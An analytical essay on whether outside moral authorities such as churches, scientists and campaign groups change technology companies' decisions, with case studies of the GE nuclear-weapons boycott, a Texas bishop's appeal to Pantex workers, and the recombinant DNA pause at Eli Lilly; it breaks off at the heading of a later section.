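# Do Outside Moral Authorities Change Technology Companies' Decisions?

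## What outside moral authorities are and how to tell whether they changed a decision

Churches, professional societies, charitable foundations and campaign groups have pressed or advised technology companies for about half a century, over nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops, personal data and now artificial intelligence. It is hard to tell whether they change what companies decide, rather than what companies say, and individual cases suggest opposite answers. In 1999 the seed company Monsanto promised not to sell sterile seeds, a few months after the president of the Rockefeller Foundation urged it to give them up. In 2019 Google announced an outside panel on the ethics of AI and dissolved it about a week later.

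### Moral authority

Moral authority is the influence an actor has because others think it right or disinterested, rather than because it can pay, punish or make law. In *Moral Power*, the sociologists Mehta and Winship study a nearly identical concept, the degree to which an actor's perceived moral stature lets it persuade others to adopt a belief or take a course of action. They argue that an actor needs three things to have this power. People must believe that it acts from principle and not from self-interest. They must think it capable of sound judgement, which in a technical field includes knowing the field. It must also have standing, meaning that people accept it as a member of the community the question belongs to. Mehta and Winship say that moral philosophers have the intentions and the capability but little standing on many social and political questions.

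Moral authority depends on the audience. An evangelical minister's case against gay marriage may persuade other evangelicals but not atheists. Hall's *Moral Authority as a Power Resource* (1997) compares moral authority with money, which works only because people share a convention of accepting it. Medieval popes could help bring down an emperor because kings and emperors drew their own legitimacy from religion. A modern company does not get its right to operate from a church, so a church starts with much less power over it.

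Moral authority is also easy to lose. Mehta found that during the passage of No Child Left Behind, the American school-testing law of 2002, legislators discounted the large teachers' unions because they saw them as defending their own members. The Education Trust, a think tank with fewer than 50 staff, became a central player because of its record and its reports. An ethics adviser on a company's payroll likewise risks being discounted as self-interested.

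The bodies that approach companies have different things to offer or withhold. A church can give a company its blessing and a hearing among its members. Many churches and religious orders also hold shares, so they can file a shareholder proposal, which investors vote on at the annual meeting but which usually does not bind the company. A professional society represents people with relevant expertise, some of whom work for the company. It can offer technical judgement or tell its members that a product breaches their code of conduct. A foundation has contacts, access to senior people and money for research, and because of that money its influence is seldom purely moral. A campaign group often has little to offer a company except an end to its campaign. "Engagement" covers any sustained dealing between such a body and a company, friendly or hostile, from private dialogue to a boycott. It includes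 service on an advisory board, a group of outsiders whom the company picks to advise it, usually without power to block a decision.

### Three routes to a decision

The sociologist Brayden King (2011) notes that companies, compared with governments, leave decisions to a few senior managers and give people who own no shares few regular ways to be heard. In a later chapter, *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism* (2016), King asks why those managers would concede to weaker outsiders whose concerns most customers and investors do not share. Religious investors are one example, because their grievances are moral rather than economic. Yet such groups have won significant concessions, meaning that companies publicly agreed to some or all of what campaigners demanded. They can do this in three ways: persuasion, approval and leverage.

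Persuasion means changing the minds of the people who decide, as when an executive hears an argument, comes to think a product wrong or unwise, and drops it. Because so few people decide, persuading one of them may be enough, provided the outsider can get a meeting. Mehta and Winship expect moral stature to matter most where people share principles but disagree about how to apply them, and where some have not yet taken a side. A management team divided over a new product can fit that description. Persuasion also leaves the least evidence, since the executive may be the only person who knows it happened.

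A moral authority can also grant or refuse its approval. Mehta and Winship describe how the Ten Point Coalition, a group of black inner-city clergy, worked with the Boston police against gang violence in the 1990s. Residents believed that the ministers knew what the police were doing and would loudly denounce anything illegitimate. A senior officer said this trust let the police intervene more aggressively than they otherwise might have. But the police also checked with the ministers before intervening to make sure they thought the plan was appropriate. This constraint depended on the ministers knowing what the police were doing and being ready to criticise their own partners.

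Leverage is the harm that the authority can do to a company through customers, investors, staff, regulators or the press. *The Consequences of Social Movements* (Bosi, Giugni and Uba, 2016) summarises an account by Joseph Luders in which the target of a campaign weighs what it would lose by giving in against what it would lose by holding out. For companies, the harm from holding out is often less direct than lost sales. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King finds that boycotts rarely hurt revenue and that press coverage predicts their success better than the number of consumers who join. Campaigners seem to know this. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes the boycott of Heinz over dolphins that died in tuna fishing. The organisers wanted to link the killing of dolphins to a firm that presented itself as health-conscious and caring, and they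 did not claim that they would reduce its revenue.

Activism can also affect investors. Vasi and King's *Social Movements, Risk Perceptions, and Economic Outcomes* (2012) examined environmental activism against American firms between 2004 and 2008. Activism by people with a direct tie to the firm, such as shareholders and employees, affected how risky outsiders thought its environmental practices were, and that perceived risk hurt its financial performance. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015) reports that traditional activist groups rely on boycotts and protests, which are associated with more media attention, while religious groups and activist investors rely more on lawsuits and shareholder votes, which are associated with investors' perceptions of risk. So a church may influence a company through its shareholders with little press coverage.

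In practice the routes overlap. When a foundation president addresses a board, the directors may hear an argument, a possible endorsement and a warning of worse press to come, and they may not know which moved them. Campaigners also switch routes. Boycott leaders interviewed for Garrett's *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts* (1987) often said they had turned to a boycott only after managers refused to listen. Some research suggests that a campaign needs more than one route, but the findings are mixed and concern governments more than companies. Bosi and colleagues cite work in which disruptive protest had little direct effect in the United States, Italy or Switzerland, and other work in which it explained the results of protests against privatisation in India better than persuasion did.

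### What counts as a change

Suppose campaigners object to a company that sells data on where people's phones have been. The weakest result is a change in words only, where the company publishes privacy principles and keeps selling the data. A new procedure or disclosure is somewhat stronger, such as an internal review of each large sale or a yearly list of the kinds of buyer. A change in terms is stronger still, where the company keeps selling the data but turns away some buyers or removes home addresses first. The strongest result is that the company withdraws the product or leaves the business.

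Altered terms and withdrawals are concrete decisions, meaning choices to build, sell, stop, delay or alter something. A review procedure leads to a concrete decision only when it blocks or changes a sale. Concessions can sit at any level of this ranking, so a campaign can win many of them without causing a concrete decision. The ranking also doesn't measure importance, since altered terms on a company's main product may matter far more than the withdrawal of a minor one.

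This may undervalue words. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* warns that looking only at policy change misses shifts in power and culture, and it cites the sociologist William Gamson's argument that winning public support is critical to policy change. A statement of principles could work this way if staff or reporters later hold the company to it. It makes sense to credit the statement only when a later decision follows, and to expect that often none will. Bosi and colleagues review research finding that, in lawmaking, movements are better at getting an issue onto the agenda than at getting a policy adopted or carried out.

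Knowing what changed is the start. Two more questions apply to every past case: would it have changed anyway, and did it last?

The last of these is durability, whether a changed decision still held after attention faded or management changed. A company may reverse a decision when the executive who believed in it leaves, or when the bad press that prompted it stops. Long survival can also mislead. A company may keep a promise to forgo a product for twenty years because the product stopped making commercial sense, in which case the promise was easy to keep and had little effect.

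### Judging the cause

Attribution is judging how much of a change the engagement caused, given whatever else was pushing the same way. It calls for an estimate of something nobody observed, namely what the company would have done if left alone. Imagine ten similar companies that no campaigner approached. If seven of them dropped the same product within two years, the company under pressure would probably have dropped it too, and the campaign may at most have hurried it along. If none of them did, the campaign looks much more important. (Hurrying counts for something. Two years without a dangerous product is a real benefit.)

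Timing is the easiest evidence to get and among the weakest. A decision that managers had settled before the campaign began can hardly be its result, but even one announced afterwards may already have been under way for months. Internal records such as minutes and emails are much better evidence because they can show what worried managers before they explained the decision publicly, but these records seldom come out except through lawsuits, leaks or archives. The company's stated reasons are easy to find but need checking against its circumstances, because falling sales, a pending law, a technical failure or a new chief executive could each explain the same decision. Bosi and colleagues recommend combining statistical comparison with interviews and process tracing (reconstructing a decision step by step), and following the consequences over the long term.

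Boston shows why a comparison is needed. *The Boston Globe* helped create the story of "the Boston Miracle", which credited the partnership between police and ministers with an 80 percent fall in the city's homicide rate over the 1990s. But homicide also fell steeply in New York and other large American cities in those years, so some of Boston's fall would probably have happened without the ministers. We cannot tell how much from the sequence of events in Boston alone.

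The people who know most about a decision also have reasons to distort their account of it. Managers who openly give in to critics make those critics more credible. McDonnell and King argue that this makes prosocial claims useful to companies, because these public statements about their good works answer an attack without acknowledging the attackers. In a study of 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005, they found that the targeted companies made significantly more of these claims afterwards. Managers who want to avoid giving critics credibility have good reason to cite weak sales when they drop a disputed product. A company that cut a product to save money may instead be tempted to credit a moral authority, such as a bishop, since it loses nothing by doing so.

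Campaigners need victories, and a group that competes for donors gains by presenting a company's retreat as its own work. Schmitz, in *International NGOs*, records the complaint, which he does not fully accept, that international non-governmental organisations have grown so large and professional that they risk putting competition for limited resources ahead of their missions. King (2026), in *Activism and its Consequences for Social Evaluation*, treats activism as affecting the reputations of activists and their causes as well as those of their targets. The most trustworthy testimony goes against the speaker's interest, as when a manager admits that critics forced the decision or a campaigner concedes that the market did.

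Garrett tried to get around the problem by promising anonymity and approaching both sides of 30 consumer boycotts from the early 1980s. He reached 23 of the targets and 24 of the boycott leaders. Even the press record was not fully reliable. He had found 38 boycotts by searching newspaper and periodical indexes, but had to drop three because the managers and supposed leaders told him no boycott had taken place.

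### Ethics washing

Companies sometimes seek ethical advice or use ethical language mainly to look responsible or to ward off regulation, a practice called ethics washing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics in such cases as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In its account, the company publishes values pages and principles documents, while product plans, release dates and partnerships shape the real decisions. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, goes further, treating current work on algorithmic fairness and value alignment as a distraction that helps technology giants avoid legal regulation. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that people have used the word "ethics" to push for deregulation and self-regulation, but warns against dismissing ethics altogether just because companies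 abuse it.

The charge is about motive, but a company can want good advice and a good name at the same time. The Boston police went to the ministers before they acted because they wanted to look legitimate. Similarly, McDonnell, King and Soule suggest in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* that firms repeatedly targeted by activists set up ways of managing social issues as a defence, and become more receptive to later challenges through these contentious dealings.

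A company's interest in its reputation is poor evidence that the advice it gets is a sham. It matters more whether the advisers can find out what the company is doing and are free to object in public. Mehta and Winship call it moral surrogacy when one actor's moral standing is used to strengthen another's position. For example, supporters of No Child Left Behind answered their critics by pointing to the civil rights groups that backed the law. Those groups had pressed for the law's aims themselves, but advisers who see only what a company chooses to show them, and who have agreed to keep quiet about it, lend their standing to decisions they had no chance to affect.

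## Churches, a consumer boycott and General Electric's exit from nuclear weapons

In August 1981 Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, Texas, publicly urged workers at Pantex to consider what they were doing and find other work. Pantex, a Department of Energy plant 17 miles outside the city, assembled America's nuclear weapons. Matthiesen could not cost the plant any money or stop Washington from ordering warheads, so his appeal is about as close as a real case gets to moral authority without leverage. It persuaded almost nobody at the plant. Five years later a campaign group called INFACT launched a boycott of General Electric (GE), a leading maker of nuclear weapons parts, and churches joined it as customers. GE eventually left the business, though probably not mainly because of the boycott.

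### The bishop and the Pantex workers

Matthiesen came to his position slowly. In *Let's drop the bomb* (U.S. Catholic, 2010), he recalled that as a parish priest near the plant he had reassured parishioners who had qualms about working there, and had referred them to the bishop. After he became bishop himself in 1980, a nun challenged him to condemn the plant, and his council of priests seconded her. A deacon who worked there came with his wife to ask whether the job was morally acceptable. Then the White House approved the assembly at Pantex of the neutron bomb, a warhead that releases more radiation and does less material damage than other nuclear weapons. Most of Matthiesen's statement argued against that decision. According to the Texas Observer (1981), only one sentence dealt with workers resigning.

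About 2,400 people worked at Pantex. One of them resigned, according to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a study of the plant and its neighbours. Bishop Matthiesen's obituary in the National Catholic Reporter, *Matthiesen, antinuclear activist-bishop, dies at 88*, says "at least one" worker resigned and names Eloy Ramos, a father of four who said he felt honoured to be the first to quit over nuclear arms.

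A few others at least considered it. Matthiesen created a Solidarity Peace Fund to help disaffected workers, and a local charity, Catholic Family Services, offered them the job counselling it already gave to anyone in the community. By February 1982 the charity had received several calls from Pantex employees, according to The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982). By then many of their colleagues had cancelled their gifts to United Way, the joint fundraising body that supported some of the charity's programmes. To ease tensions, the charity returned $10,000 that the bishop had donated, even though he had not earmarked it for Pantex workers and no United Way money paid for the counselling, which continued. Time's *U.S. bishops tackle El Salvador, nukes, poverty and abortion* reports that the bishop's appeal led United Way to cut off a $61,000 annual grant. The financial pressure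 in Amarillo therefore came from the bishop's opponents and fell on a Catholic charity.

Holley (1982) reported in *How Much Is Enough?* that a year after the appeal, the plant had 2,500 workers and a $90 million budget, and was assembling at least three weapons a day. National unemployment was 9.8 percent. About a hundred people came to a weekend hearing in Amarillo on the effects of nuclear weapons plants. The Texas Observer (1982) quoted a participant who said a recent peace march had drawn eight people, too few to make much of a target for the beer bottles. Critics accused Matthiesen of being a Russian spy.

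The bishop's credentials probably don't explain this. By Mehta and Winship's account of moral power, he was well placed, since he stood to gain nothing, came from Texas and had spent most of his working life near the plant. But anyone who agreed with him had to give up a well-paid job in a year when it was hard to find another, and many residents were proud of the plant. Executives are easier to persuade to drop a product in one respect, because they usually keep their jobs.

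Matthiesen had more effect on his own church. In September 1981 the bishops of Texas told the state's Catholics that they fully supported his appeal. Some people later credited that statement with moving the national bishops' conference to set up a committee on nuclear arms, whose work led to the 1983 pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*. The bishops first voted to condemn nuclear weapons totally, but in the final vote they accepted them as a temporary deterrent under strict conditions. Matthiesen wrote that they had also agreed to review the question every five years and to condemn the weapons once the Cold War ended. By his account in 2010, they had never put the question back on the agenda of their general assembly.

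### INFACT's boycott

INFACT, already known for a long boycott of Nestlé over the marketing of infant formula in poor countries, began its campaign against nuclear weapons makers in 1984. Although the government placed the orders, INFACT thought the contractors were largely responsible for them. Miller (1990), in *Infact's General Electric Boycott*, sets out the group's argument that companies such as GE lobbied for new weapons and shaped public opinion, and so created demand for the weapons they supplied. If this was right, driving GE out of the business might reduce the number of weapons.

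The fullest account of the campaign is *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), Multinational Monitor's interview with INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey. INFACT started with about a dozen weapons makers, narrowed the list to three and chose GE, which Mulvey said was involved in more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. It warned GE in 1985 and launched the boycott on June 12, 1986. GE also sold light bulbs and refrigerators under the slogan "We Bring Good Things to Life", so it had a wholesome image that the campaign could damage.

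Labour unions, religious groups and health associations joined the boycott's launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. A television commercial showed a GE refrigerator full of milk cartons labelled with radiation warnings. GE, then the country's fourth-largest weapons contractor, answered that it too wanted peace and thought it right to support the government. A GE Stockholders' Alliance Against Nuclear Power also backed the boycott, but its head would not disclose how many members it had or how much stock they held. Shareholder pressure seems to have been the weakest part of the campaign, since INFACT's leaders did not mention it when they later explained how they had won.

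By January 1989, more than 270,000 people had signed pledges to boycott GE and more than 200 organisations had endorsed the campaign, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989). INFACT estimated that over 3 million people were taking part, about eleven for each signature. There is no good way to check that estimate or to tell how many light bulb sales GE lost because of the boycott.

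Hospital purchases were easier to trace. GE's medical division sold scanners, some costing millions of dollars, and many of its customers were religiously affiliated hospitals. INFACT and its allies asked doctors and hospitals to buy from other suppliers, or at least to challenge GE's sales staff about the weapons. Mulvey said they chose this division because the contradiction between life-saving equipment and nuclear weapons was so plain. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an affiliate of a group that had won the Nobel Peace Prize, endorsed the boycott around 1989. At that time INFACT could name only five hospitals, mostly church-sponsored, that had bought elsewhere, at a cost to GE of $2.76 million. By April 1992, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992), it was claiming 34 hospitals and $43 million. New entries on its list included a CT scanner for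 $808,500 at a hospital of the Sisters of St. Francis in Pennsylvania and an MRI system for $2.2 million at a hospital in Basel. INFACT did not name every hospital, and identified one only as "a New England Hospital".

By this point the churches had economic as well as moral influence. Matthiesen had asked individuals to give up their wages, whereas a Catholic hospital could buy a comparable scanner from one of GE's competitors with little sacrifice, and GE would notice the lost sale. The United Methodist Church also joined the boycott, and the United Church of Christ and its hospitals followed in the summer of 1992. *General Electric on parole* (Burch, 1993), a campaigner's article, suggests that the United Church of Christ's endorsement may have been the final push.

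INFACT also had a film, *Deadly Deception*, which contrasted GE's advertising with the experience of people harmed by its nuclear work, including workers who had raised safety problems at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York. It won the Academy Award for best documentary short in March 1992, and during the broadcast the filmmaker, Debra Chasnoff, called for a boycott of GE.

GE refused to meet INFACT. But by Mulvey's account its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew by helicopter to Philadelphia to meet several religious orders about their support for the boycott, and the head of the medical division met people making large purchasing decisions. GE seems to have been willing to talk to churches and customers as long as it did not have to recognise the campaign. Mulvey also said GE's image advertising rose by 400 percent in the first four years. That would fit McDonnell and King's finding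 that boycotted companies tend to publicise their good works.

INFACT's numbers should be treated with some caution because they changed between accounts. At the end of the boycott, the group put lost medical sales at $50.5 million. Mulvey later said at least $75 million, and *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993), from Corporate Accountability, as INFACT was later called, says over $100 million. Kelle Louaillier, a later director, returned to "over $50 million" in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, but also said that 18 million people had taken part in the campaign's opening events, six times the number of boycotters INFACT estimated in 1989.

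### Why GE sold

On November 23, 1992, GE announced that it would sell its aerospace business to the defence company Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. The business had 37,700 employees and made satellites, missile guidance systems and warship radar. When the sale closed in April 1993, INFACT declared victory and called off the boycott.

GE gave a different reason for selling its aerospace business to Martin Marietta. Welch said that GE's businesses had to be first or second in their markets, or have a way of getting there. In *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* (Stroud, 1992), a company spokesman said that aerospace was one of several leaders but lacked the scale to lead as the industry changed. The Cold War had ended and defence companies were merging. One analyst expected defence spending to fall by 5 percent in real terms within five years, and said that many companies were coping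 either by getting out or by "buying a bigger part of a shrinking pie".

GE's strategy was already several years old when it sold its aerospace business, so the company had not invented it afterward to explain the sale, as companies often do. In 1987 GE had agreed to sell its consumer electronics business, which had 31,000 employees and more than $3 billion in annual sales, to the French company Thomson. No campaign over nuclear weapons explains that sale. In return GE got Thomson's medical equipment unit, which built up the division that INFACT's hospital campaign later targeted. The aerospace sale surprised industry analysts, but Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, found that people who followed GE thought it entirely consistent with how Welch ran the company.

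Mulvey granted that the Cold War had ended and that GE foresaw a smaller market. She called the campaign "one major part" of the explanation, a more modest claim than the campaign's slogans. She argued that analysts thought GE could have taken a growing share of the shrinking market, so its choice not to do so showed that the boycott had changed the costs and benefits. Her argument has some merit, because the aerospace business was still profitable, with operating income of $655 million in 1991 and margins between 9.2 and 14.2 percent since 1983. But a rule of leading each market or leaving it can also explain why a company sells a profitable business, especially when a buyer offers $3 billion.

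INFACT claimed that the boycott cost GE $50.5 million over nearly seven years, or about $7 million a year. About $40 million of that was added between the physicians' endorsement and April 1992, a rate of roughly $16 million a year, although some of the increase may only mean that INFACT got better at finding cases. The table compares both rates with GE's own figures. The medical division's revenue comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *GE boycott ends, victory declared*, and the other GE figures come from Stroud.

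| GE figure | Amount per year | Average claimed loss ($7 million) | Later claimed loss ($16 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $60.2 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Medical division revenue | about $3.5 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Aerospace operating income | $655 million | 1% | 2.4% |

The last row overstates the boycott's effect, because it compares lost sales with profit, and GE would have kept only part of those sales as profit. Mulvey believed the true losses, including sales that hospitals could not publicise, were in the hundreds of millions. Even a loss of $300 million would average about $43 million a year, less than 7 percent of what the aerospace business earned.

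Still, the losses could have mattered more than these ratios suggest. They fell on the medical division, whose managers had nothing to do with weapons but had to explain them to customers. A manager who loses a $2 million order because of what another part of the company makes has good reason to complain to the chief executive. Mulvey said that INFACT was trying to create this tension, and that it obtained briefing books GE had prepared for its medical sales staff. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging wrote that the medical division "bore the brunt" of the reaction against GE and would be relieved to see the boycott end. The claimed losses were also growing, and in 1992 a manager might have worried more about the trend than the total.

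A better reason not to dismiss the boycott on arithmetic alone is that the cost of giving in, the other half of Luders's comparison, may have been small. GE received $3.05 billion for the business that earned it $655 million a year. If Welch thought the business was worth roughly that much, leaving cost GE almost nothing, and even a small nuisance could have tipped the decision. On this view, however, the main reason for the sale was the fall in defence spending, which made leaving attractive. The boycott would at most have settled a close call or brought the sale forward.

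The terms of the sale suggest that the boycott was not GE's main concern. GE sold a great deal that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It kept its aircraft engines, including military ones, and took $1 billion of the price in Martin Marietta preferred stock, along with two seats on the board. If GE had mainly wanted to be rid of the nuclear issue, it would have had reason to cut its ties more completely.

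GE had also been cutting back its nuclear weapons work before the sale. Mulvey said it fell from about 11 percent of GE's revenue in 1986 to about 4 percent shortly before the deal, partly because the work shrank and partly because the rest of GE grew. The cutback came during the boycott but also as the Cold War was ending, so its timing does little to show which caused it.

Neither side's public account includes what Welch and the directors said to each other about the boycott. Mulvey's material from inside GE came from anonymous sources and sales documents, which show the company was managing a problem with its customers. She also reported that Philip Morris, INFACT's next target, contacted GE in May 1993 to learn from its experience. So another large company thought the boycott worth studying, though it may only have wanted advice on how to endure one. On the available evidence, GE would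 probably have sold the business in the early 1990s anyway, and the boycott may have made the decision a little easier.

### Where the work went

GE's withdrawal was complete, but it had much less effect on the weapons themselves. Martin Marietta took over the contracts and staff, and GE's central research laboratory agreed to keep supplying research for aerospace technologies. Burch thought the boycott had won its main demand but pointed out that GE was still lobbying for nuclear weapons and working on military helicopter engines.

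Louaillier noted that by the end of the campaign the United States was no longer producing nuclear bombs. The end of the Cold War and the 1989 closure of the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado after a contamination scandal are better explanations for that than GE's exit, since GE's work had passed to a new owner.

If contractors create demand by lobbying, as INFACT argued, the transfer looks worse, because the new contractor, Martin Marietta, had more reason than GE to want the Department of Energy's budget to grow. By Mulvey's figures, nuclear weapons brought in only about 4 percent of GE's revenue by the end. Martin Marietta got 29 percent of its 1991 income from Department of Energy contracts, according to *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, though not all of that was for weapons work.

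Martin Marietta also replaced the telephone company AT&T, another household name, as manager of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons. AT&T had managed the lab since 1949 at President Truman's request, without charging a fee or making a profit. In May 1992, six months before the GE deal, AT&T announced that it would not renew its contract, which ran until September 1993. It gave little explanation at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*, but a Sandia vice president confirmed that AT&T was worried about liability for accidents and pollution. *Physics Today* later reported the company's view that, with the Cold War over, it was time to leave nuclear weapons work and concentrate on telecommunications.

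None of these accounts mentions a boycott of AT&T, which strengthens the suspicion that GE would have left without a boycott too. But the two cases aren't closely matched, because AT&T earned nothing from Sandia and could leave easily, whereas GE's aerospace business made money.

Sandia's president, Albert Narath, gave one reason for AT&T's departure that sounds more like INFACT's. In Sandia Lab News' *AT&T's Departure* (1992), he said that the relationship created "the potential for adverse publicity", a threat to a company that now had to compete for many customers. Narath was speaking for the laboratory, not AT&T, and he also cited competition, the government's tighter control of its laboratories and other companies' ability to do the job. If he was right about the publicity, years of antinuclear protest may have made weapons work less attractive to consumer companies, including ones that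 nobody was boycotting. AT&T's managers almost certainly knew what was happening to GE, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced them.

AT&T's departure made little difference to the laboratory's weapons work. The Department of Energy chose Martin Marietta from fewer than 30 bidders and agreed to pay it $10.3 million in fees for the first year. Narath stayed on as director. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* describes the change as "marked by continuity". Lockheed Martin, formed when Martin Marietta later merged with Lockheed, had run the laboratory for 23 years when it lost the contract to a Honeywell subsidiary, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 5*. A government that wants weapons can usually find another contractor, so getting one company to stop matters much more when nobody else can readily take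 over its work, or when the company's exit persuades others to stay away.

### Pressure on investors and governments

GE was an unusually good target because it sold light bulbs to households and scanners to Catholic hospitals. A company that sells mainly to governments gives consumers very little to boycott, so the sale to Martin Marietta put the weapons work largely beyond the reach of a boycott like INFACT's. Some campaigners have turned to finance instead. Don't Bank on the Bomb, which published the interview with Louaillier, presses banks and other investors to stop financing nuclear weapons makers. A church with a pension fund can take part even if it owns no hospitals. But when an investor sells shares, somebody else buys them, just as Martin Marietta took over GE's weapons work. Selling would hurt the company only if enough investors refused to finance it that raising money became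 harder or more expensive, or if the embarrassment worried its managers.

Some bishops still object to the weapons programme itself. John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe, has recently argued against plans to make new plutonium cores for warheads. He says that all of the planned production would go into newly designed weapons rather than maintain the existing stockpile, and that these weapons could lead the United States to resume explosive nuclear testing. Contractors can decline such work, as GE and AT&T eventually did, but only the government can cancel it.

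## Scientists and theologians advising early biotechnology companies

In July 1974 a committee of prominent molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers and the drug company Eli Lilly stopped, although the committee had no power over them. Seven years later, almost none of the Pantex workers left their jobs when Bishop Matthiesen appealed to them. The biologists were asking for much less, since nobody had to give up a job to pause the experiments, and they were addressing people in their own field.

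Biotechnology companies later heard from religious leaders too. In 1995 about 185 religious leaders opposed patents on human genes and animals, and in 1998 the company Geron put theologians on an ethics advisory board. Neither effort seems to have changed any company's decisions. The biologists had more effect, but by the end of the 1970s regulators also supported them.

### The pause and the 10-litre limit

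Scientists working in the field were the first to raise concerns about the new technique. In 1973 a group of them wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about its promise and possible hazards, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. The next year, Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had helped to invent the technique, led the committee that called for the pause. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on precautions under which work could resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on those precautions in June 1976. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported, and that other federal agencies then applied them to the research they funded.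 A company spending its own money could therefore legally ignore them.

The best evidence of what Lilly did is *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*, a 1983 article in *Science* by Irving Johnson, the company's vice president for research. Johnson wrote that work stopped until after Asilomar, at Lilly and elsewhere. A company executive has an obvious reason to say this, but Johnson also complained that the rules from Asilomar were needlessly strict, so the article doesn't read like an attempt to flatter the scientists who wrote them.

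The threat of legislation came too late to explain the pause. Fredrickson, who as director of NIH had to deal with most of the 12 bills in the 95th Congress, dates the first to February 1977 in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. That was two and a half years after the call. Lilly's managers may have guessed in 1974 that regulation would follow if scientists ignored the warning, but the simpler explanation is that the company's researchers took it seriously. They had begun working on recombinant DNA before Berg's group published its method in 1972, so they belonged to the community Berg was addressing. The committee also met Mehta and Winship's conditions for moral power, since its members knew the subject, had standing with the people they were asking, and were proposing to delay their own experiments.

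The pause also required little sacrifice from a company. Lilly had a commercial interest in the technique, because it made insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle and feared a shortage. But Johnson quotes a remark in the journal Nature that in 1975 even optimists thought commercial genetic engineering was a decade away, so a company that paused would give up a year of early laboratory work rather than a product.

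Fredrickson wrote, however, that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" and that some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. This was one reason NIH issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, which left it open to a lawsuit. So moral authority alone restrained researchers for about two years, and they expected formal rules to replace it.

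Genentech, founded in California in 1976, fell largely outside those rules because it paid for its own experiments. Klee, in a blog post that is a weaker source than the others here, says its only real exposure to them came through the universities whose technology it licensed. University teams at Harvard and in San Francisco were trying to make human insulin at the same time, under the conditions attached to federal grants. *Sources of Medical Technology* (National Academies, 1995) recounts that Genentech succeeded first, despite having no income and few resources. Lilly had hired Genentech to make the insulin, and the companies announced their success in September 1978. Klee thinks Genentech had this chance because it was free from the rules. If so, the guidelines affected who made the first genetically engineered insulin more than whether anyone made it, much as GE's weapons work had carried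 on under a new owner.

Lilly still had to produce insulin in bulk, and the guidelines were a real obstacle because they limited cultures of recombinant organisms to 10 litres. Johnson says the scientists at Asilomar chose this figure because it was about the most that ordinary laboratory centrifuges could handle, and that nobody had suggested a larger volume of a safe organism would be more dangerous. Few people at the meeting knew anything about industrial fermentation. People in industry, who were used to containing much larger volumes, never thought the limit was reasonable.

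Lilly asked for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit anyway. Its June 1979 application to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH body that oversaw the guidelines, was the first for an exception. The committee recommended approval in September, and a month later the NIH director allowed Lilly to use 150-litre containers. Committee members and NIH officials visited the plant before a further increase, to 2,000 litres, in 1980. By 1983 Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon (about 38,000-litre) fermentors, nearly 4,000 times the original limit.

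The threat of legislation partly explains why Lilly asked for permission it did not legally need, though perhaps less than it seems to. Some of the bills in Congress would have covered all recombinant DNA research, private as well as public, and carried heavy penalties. Scientists' organisations lobbied hard against them. By Fredrickson's account, legislators steadily lost enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978, so the danger of a new law had mostly passed by the time Lilly applied.

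The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was a more immediate concern. In December 1978 it announced plans to propose its own rules for recombinant DNA work. At about the same time, Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, moved to have the FDA and other regulators use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies. Lilly needed the FDA's approval to sell insulin in the United States, and it would have been foolish to seek that approval for a product made in defiance of the government's safety committee.

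Lilly also wanted public approval. Johnson expected many people to think the technology risky, and Lilly's scientists testified in both houses of Congress and took part in the committee's meetings. The company gave the committee detailed engineering specifications, even though Fredrickson had noted that NIH had only limited power to keep such commercial information secret. In return, Lilly probably got both the committee's endorsement and an easier FDA review.

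The scientists' standing therefore explains the pause fairly well, while Lilly's later compliance owed more to regulators' leverage. Complying didn't delay Lilly much. It received permission about four months after its first application, and regulators in four countries approved the insulin in 1982. The FDA never issued the rules it had announced.

Officials lifted the 10-litre limit because the reasons for it had weakened, so it would be unfair to count its removal as a failure of durability, as if a company had dropped it once people stopped watching. Berg's committee had asked for time to assess the risks, and experts on infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had largely left out at the start, thought the laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli probably could not cause an epidemic. Critics objected in 1980, however, that nobody had properly studied the hazards of production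 on an industrial scale.

### The 1995 appeal against patents on life

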